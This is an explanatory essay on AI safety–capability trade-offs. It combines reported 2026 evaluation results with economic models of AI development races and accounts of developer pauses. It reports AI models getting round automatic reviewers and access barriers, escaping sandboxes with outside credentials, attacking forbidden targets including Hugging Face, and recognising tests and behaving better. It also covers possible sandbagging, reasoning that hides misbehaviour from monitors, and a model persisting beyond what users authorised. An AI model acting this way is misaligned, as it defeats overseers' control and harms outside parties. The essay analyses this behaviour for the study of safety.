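GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, compared with Sol's 83.0%. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra also misbehaved less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
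|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

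OpenAI ran these tests without most of its usual safeguards, to see how the models themselves behave. It wrote the first two tests after Astra's training had ended, so it can't have trained the model on them. The last row is based on 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. Counts of that size typically vary by about 6 to 9 by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Astra was also better at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with harmless ones. But it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, and its written reasoning was less informative to monitors.

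Anthropic's recent models show a similar improvement. Anthropic tested each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model's actions. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

Fable 5.2 was more capable than 5.1 and escaped less often. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表* (2026) reports that Fable's score on a test of whether software maintainers would accept its code rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between the two versions. Anthropic also cut the price by 20%.

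Other releases look more like trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the opposite pattern. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often but refused malicious requests least often. Even Mythos 5.2 did not improve on everything. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that some of its harmlessness scores slipped, although most remained very high.

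### Why successive models can't settle the question

Astra differs from Sol in much more than its safety training. OpenAI says it improved alignment at every stage, from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. Better combinations of safety and capability have therefore probably become possible, which can hide a trade-off between the two.

Suppose a company's old model scores 70 for capability and 70 for safety. New methods let the company build either a model that scores 95 for capability and 70 for safety or one that scores 90 and 80, and it releases the second. The company has given up 5 points of capability for 10 points of safety. Outsiders may still conclude that there was no trade-off, because they see both scores rise and never see the first model.

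A fair test of how safeguards affect capability needs two versions of the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close, because they differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic says they perform almost identically in sessions where Fable's classifiers do not trigger. In the other sessions, users lose Fable's advantage over Opus 4.8. The comparison shows a trade-off that is small for most people and large for a few, but it covers only the classifiers. To measure how alignment training affects capability, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos 5 with an equally well-trained version that had no alignment training.

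### Models that recognise a test

Safety scores can also mislead because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In half of the trials, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

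| Model | Took the shortcut, no warning | Took the shortcut after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the warning, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 40% less often than the older model, compared with 87% less often with the warning. A researcher using an obvious test would therefore have reported more than twice the real improvement. The model improved even without the warning, so recognising the test explains only part of its progress. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

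Anthropic also looks for test awareness in a model's internal signals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that such awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

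Simulated tests may make a model look better or worse than it would be in reality. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could reach the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it believed nobody would be hurt, the test makes it look worse than it would be in reality.

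OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by replaying real work. For the last row of the table comparing Sol with Astra, it took past coding tasks by its staff and had each model write a new final turn. When another model tried to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

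This is some of the best evidence that Astra behaves better, but Astra may have received fewer flags partly because OpenAI's monitor missed some incidents. The monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning to find misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. The monitor is less likely to have missed openly destructive acts, such as deleting files, because it can detect them from the actions alone.

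Test awareness can distort capability scores as well. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers could then misjudge both the model's safety and its capability.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores correlated with general capabilities and training compute across dozens of models and safety benchmarks, and found that many of the correlations were high. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety.

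Suppose a safety score is usually close to 20 + 0.8 × capability across existing models. A company's old model has a capability of 60 and a safety score of 68, which matches the formula. Its new model has a capability of 80 and a safety score of 85. The company could advertise a 17-point gain, but the formula gives 84 for a model with a capability of 80, so only 1 point is progress beyond what usually comes with capability.

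Safety and capability rise together on a benchmark like this, and that may be a free lunch if the benchmark measures something that matters. But it isn't evidence that safety work has no trade-offs, because most of the gain would have come without any safety work. The correlation may also arise because the companies that can afford the most computing do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since scores from coin tosses wouldn't correlate with capability.

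In Anthropic's sandbox tests, how often a model used outside files or credentials seems to depend more on when Anthropic trained it than on how capable it is. Sonnet 5.5, from a less capable class of models than Mythos, did so in 5.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This suggests that changes in training reduced the rate. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about reliability. They found that calibration and rule-keeping improved noticeably while consistency barely did, and they take this as a sign that developers had worked on the first two.

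## Economic models of how much safety developers pay for

The experiments on safety training suggest that better training methods can make safety cheap, but a developer still has to decide how much of it to pay for. A precaution can benefit society by much more than it costs and still be a bad investment for the company that pays for it.

Suppose a six-month delay would lower a company's profits by $200 million and reduce the probability of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would save society $1 billion on average, five times its cost. But a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so outsiders would bear the other 90% of the damage. The delay would save the owners only $100 million on average, half of what it costs them, so they will turn it down. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

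Competition makes the delay even less attractive. If a rival uses the six months to launch first, the company loses its market as well as its $200 million. Society gains little, because it faces the risk of an accident from the rival's product instead.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which *n* teams each try to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

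Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain ε*se*/μ equals the loss ε/*n* when

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

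Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 1.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

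Information about capabilities also adds to the danger. Two teams that don't know either team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. If everyone's capability is public, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because the runner-up could overtake a more careful leader by dropping all precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, which lowers *e*.

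### An invented race

A simpler race, invented here as an illustration, makes the incentives easier to follow. Each of *n* firms spends a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its *x*, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability *kx*. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, while losing and disaster are both worth nothing. Firm *i* therefore expects

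*x*ᵢ / (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) × (1 − *kx*ᵢ).

A slightly higher speed improves a firm's odds of winning but lowers the odds that its victory is worth anything. When all firms choose the same *x*, these effects balance if (*n* − 1)/(*nx*) = *k*/(1 − *kx*), which gives

*x* = (*n* − 1) / (*k*(2*n* − 1)),

up to a limit of 1. With *k* = 1, two firms each spend a third of their budget on speed, and the risk of disaster is 33%. With five firms it is 44%.

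Both firms in the race would be better off if each halved its speed to 1/6. The table shows what one firm can expect.

| | Rival's speed 1/3 | Rival's speed 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Own speed 1/6 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Each firm does better at a speed of 1/3 than at 1/6, whichever speed its rival picks. So both choose 1/3, and each expects a payoff of 0.33, when each could have expected 0.42 if both had chosen 1/6. Racing therefore leaves both firms worse off, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

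### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses a richer model of the same conflict, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

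They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms still race.

In an invented example, five firms each have a 20% chance of winning a prize worth $10 billion. There is a 40% chance that the winner causes a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs every firm $5 billion. Each firm that races therefore expects to lose $0.8 billion (0.2 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8). But a firm that drops out is still exposed to the disaster, and expects to lose $2 billion if the other four carry on and the risk stays the same. Each firm therefore prefers to race, even though all five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

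UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. A company may sincerely want industry-wide rules because they would relieve the pressure to cut corners.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can reduce the risk of doom because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting computing power could increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Above that number, extra resources have the opposite effect. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

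Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also think a firm can gain by committing to go slower, provided that its rivals believe it. The invented race shows the same effect. If one of the two firms commits to a speed of 0.28 instead of 0.33, the other's best response is about 0.32. The risk falls from 33% to 30%, the first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, and its rival's rises to 0.363. The firm that commits gains less, so each would prefer the other to do it. A cautious public project could have a similar effect by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

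### When firms hold back by themselves

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more bleakly, that a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike cancels out of each player's decision, so players race as if there were no risk, however large the risk is. The $2 billion expected loss in the five-firm example does cancel out, but only because the example assumes that one firm's departure doesn't change the risk. A firm whose restraint makes disaster less likely has a reason to hold back.

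*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how strong that reason can be. In its model, two firms each develop capability at a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Those lost profits are the only harm from a disaster that the firms care about.

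They can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with the threshold and taking no risk. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and *g* is 0.6. Pacing then gives growth of 6%. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per year, racing is worth the danger to the two firms together only if λ is below the 4 points of growth it adds. In general, pacing is at least as good for both when

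λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × growth rate when both race.

The firms may still race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and a firm will race if it expects its rival to. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

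If firms can keep new capabilities hidden for a while, pacing becomes harder, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, mostly because the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that the race is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. AI companies release models several times a year and follow one another's releases closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

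*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a first-mover advantage leads firms to launch prematurely, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, because they can learn from their rivals' experiments without paying for them, and then too few enter the market.

### Risk compensation

Better safety methods can leave a race no safer. Suppose researchers halve *k* in the invented two-firm race, from 1 to 1/2. At the old speed, the risk would fall from 33% to 17%. But because speed is now less dangerous, both firms double their spending on it, from a third of their budget to two thirds, and the risk stays at 33%. Responding to a safety measure by taking more risk is called risk compensation. The firms reach their maximum speed when *k* is 1/3, so only further improvements reduce the risk. At *k* = 1/4 it is 25%.

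Robert Trager and colleagues studied this problem for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore what happens after a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces the tool, explains that a safety improvement leaves the risk unchanged only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The post describes this as highly unlikely in practice.

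Both assumptions hold in the invented race. To see how much the formula matters, suppose a firm's chance of winning depends on the difference between its speed *x* and its rival's speed *y* instead of their ratio, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−3(*x* − *y*))).

| *k* | Speed (ratio) | Risk (ratio) | Speed (difference) | Risk (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 33% | 1 | 60% |
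| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

Under the second formula, better safety methods at first nearly double the risk. When only the ratio counts, an extra point of speed is worth less the faster both firms are going. Its value doesn't fall when the difference counts, so firms keep accelerating until they reach the limit. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the real AI industry, and the table shows that whether a partial improvement in safety helps, does nothing or does harm can depend on which one is used.

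*Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible real example. Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have. This is conjecture because nobody can observe what the companies would have released without this training.

A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that the effect requires "meaningful restraint". If developers are already going as fast as they can, a safety improvement can't make them go faster, so it is purely good. The reader thought this was the situation at the time. This is the bottom row of the table, and in GovAI's model, too, compensation is weaker when companies are near the limit of what they can build. But there is now some restraint. Anthropic's decision to limit some of Mythos 5.2's skills, described earlier, was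 a small example, and a company that holds back because of a danger may stop doing so when the danger shrinks.

### The price of computing power

In the models so far, firms divide up a budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let them buy as much computing as they like at a given price, and ask how the price affects safety. A firm uses an amount *X*ₚ for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, with the results

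*p* = *B* *X*ₚᵝ and *s* = *A* *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ.

Here *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are constants, while α and β measure how well each kind of spending works. The key parameter is θ, the size of the safety tax. If θ is large, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. θ can also be zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars if customers buy only those that are both safe and good at driving.

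Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a firm's odds of a safe outcome are 9, and it doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 6.4, and the chance of safety drops from 90% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7, and the chance rises to about 91%. Jensen and colleagues find that when the firms are identical, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Higher computing prices reduce both performance and safety work, so they help only if the extra performance would have added more risk than the extra safety work removed.

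In their computer solutions, a large enough subsidy to one firm can make disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because its rivals stop being a threat and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidies for a safety-conscious firm, meaning one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, usually help if the firm is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but they often do harm if it is only somewhat more so. A government would have to know a great deal about the firms to choose well. These results also assume that the prize for winning is fixed. If the prize grew with performance, even a firm without rivals would have a reason to spend more on performance.

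### The safety budget

Race models predict how much competing developers will invest in safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research looks at this decision within a single company, and asks when it makes sense to think of the company as having a safety budget that it spends as efficiently as it can.

This picture fits what Shlegeris calls a rushed reasonable developer, one that shares the values and beliefs of people worried about safety but can't slow down much, for instance because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Such a company picks the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. The picture also fits some companies that care less about the risk but will make concessions up to a limit, for example to keep employees who threaten to quit. If the employees choose the concessions, they will ask for the most effective ones.

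Oddly, capability research can therefore increase the safety budget. If progress brings diminishing returns, a company that makes faster progress can more easily give some of it up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

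The model fails when a company wants to satisfy someone whose beliefs about safety are mistaken or different. Suppose a company can either monitor its internal AI agents, which would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, or add visible warnings to its chatbot, which would cut it by 0.1 points. Either would slow its work by 5%. The company will choose the monitoring if it wants to reduce the risk, but it may choose the warnings if it wants to calm its critics, and with twice the budget it might just add more warnings.

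A law that capped each company's yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore the incentive to choose safety measures well, but Shlegeris doubts that any government will pass one. He expects companies to run risks so high that regulators who believed the risks were real would demand something much more drastic. When pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, he recommends asking which measures are politically feasible. That depends partly on the cost to the company, but also on whether outsiders can understand a measure and check that the company has carried it out.

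### A tax that changes with capability

A fixed safety budget may be too large at one time and too small at another. Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions show how the required tax varies with capability. To draw them, he suggests measuring safety and capability by the total investment in each so far, so that a safety tax of 10% means one dollar spent on safety for every ten spent on capability.

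Some dangers have a lasting solution. Fire-resistant materials work in small buildings and much larger ones, so the safety tax falls as the technology grows. But in computer security, every new system gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep spending. Cotton-Barratt thinks many technologies combine the two patterns, with the tax peaking and then settling at a lower, permanent level. Since nothing is perfectly safe, he draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept.

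Suppose, using made-up figures, that the required tax is 5% today, 50% at the peak and 10% afterwards. An industry that always spends 20% will look very responsible at first. But if it has invested $1 trillion in capability by the peak, it will have spent $200 billion on safety when it needed $500 billion. A race would be especially dangerous at that point, and agreements to slow down would be most valuable then.

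Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time of strong superintelligence, researchers should have a good theory of how to build safe minds. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. AI could also lower the tax by automating safety research, or help companies and countries agree to pay it. He isn't very confident in any of this, and the curve is a way of organising guesses that hasn't yet been supported by data.

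### How much risk is growth worth?

The race models predict what firms will do, whereas the economist Charles Jones asks what a society should do if it could decide collectively, without a race.

To compare money with lives, Jones uses the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, and US agencies use roughly that figure. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, applies it to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, well below $10 million. The newsletter discloses that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, though he wrote both papers below before that.

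Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* per year but has a probability δ per year of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δ*T*). Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ*v*(*c*) is less than *g*, so society should stop when

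*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

As people get richer, *v*(*c*) rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every 10% increase in consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. If γ is greater than 1, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume.

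With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, society should run the AI until *v*(*c*) reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%. If δ is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, because *g*/δ is 5 and *v*(*c*) is already 6. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up".

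People may also disagree because they have different incomes. When γ is 2, *v*(*c*) is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The first would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, and the second would accept less than 0.8%.

In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and growth without it is 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

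| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one because they don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, and rises from 30% to 91% if it does.

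Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has made the AI less dangerous.

### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that people will build the AI and asks how much of its income society should spend to make it safer. If *s* is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

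*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × value of life,

where δ is the remaining risk of extinction and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again a multiple of consumption.

In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

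| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it.

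The calculation in the March 2025 version appears to mix its units, however. It seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count the ten years of spending as one. In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the rest of an average life, ten years from now and after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.33% of that, or 0.4 years of consumption. Ten years of spending at 15.8% costs almost 1.6 years of consumption, four times as much.

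When both sides use the same units, the first dollar of spending in the main case is worth about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 15.8% figure would be right if the risk were 10%, and the 8.3% figure if it were 5%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so people who accept those estimates still have an argument for spending heavily. But his claim that a 1% risk is enough doesn't hold for the main case.

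Jones's simpler argument still holds after the correction. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 6% of income a year for two decades. That is the most anyone should pay to remove the whole risk, though, and nobody knows what removing it would cost. Jones needs to know how much a dollar reduces the probability of extinction, which can't be worked out from measurements of safety training because they compare benchmark points lost with harmful answers avoided.

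Jones adds that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, so the market almost certainly spends the wrong amount on safety. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. Jensen and colleagues' result implies that the higher price of computing would itself make AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI either.

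## What developers, regulators and the public have chosen

Companies and governments have to decide how much to give up for safety without waiting for anyone to measure θ. Their decisions are evidence of how much they valued a safeguard at the time, although outsiders rarely learn everything they gave up for it.

### A rule about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a new rule that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective",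 presumably than the competitor's.

The rule makes sense if the competitor's release has already created the risk. When hackers can get everything they need from an unguarded model, blocking the same requests on an equally capable one frustrates customers and stops few attacks. But if five developers had such a rule, one careless release could lead the other four to lower their standards, and each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk.

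80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, presents the rule as a quotation: "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Those words are not in OpenAI's announcement, and they leave out the rule's conditions. The rule seems to have changed nothing so far. OpenAI would have to announce any use of it, and did not mention one in its 2026 statements about its Astra model.

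Anthropic also rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It did so in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment during an internal hacking test. They attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Soon afterwards, the company found signs that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

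OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't quantify them. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By Leike's measure, that is a 20% tax on the monitored work. The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued while the largest run was on hold.

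OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's framework, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by weeks, but did not say how many. OpenAI also limited customers' access at first, giving Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

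It is much harder to say how much the delay improved safety. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened in a test that ran without them. If so, part of the improvement came from applying existing protections more widely, which takes computing and engineers' time but no scientific breakthrough. 80,000 Hours says testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but it names no source.

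A second halt followed within weeks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, a model that was supposed to be training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause a run after a likely serious breach unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that procedure applied here, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

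The same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell slightly short of the standard for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. It had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence makes a model more useful, but this one sometimes persisted without asking permission. Of all these decisions, this one most clearly shows safety and usefulness conflicting within a single model. Outsiders don't know how much persistence the model would have had to lose to meet the standard.

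### Testing without the internet

Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that one of Anthropic's models hacked another company after mistaking its situation for a simulation. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet.

Cutting off live internet access during tests would make such accidents less likely but also make the tests less realistic. The developer would have to build an imitation of the web, and a model that recognised the imitation might behave better than it would online.

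### The calls for a joint slowdown

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, as the race models predict. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition for slower development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the companies slow down together.

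In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet. He called for independent evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and that no company would have to give up its commercial position if everyone slowed down together.

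Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Endorsing a plan requires a company to give up very little. Anthropic's only unilateral step was to admit the evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators did not get the full employee-like access Amodei had promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

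The agreed limits face a legal obstacle because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to improve products more slowly can look like a promise to keep prices high. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even joint safety testing, and returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one.

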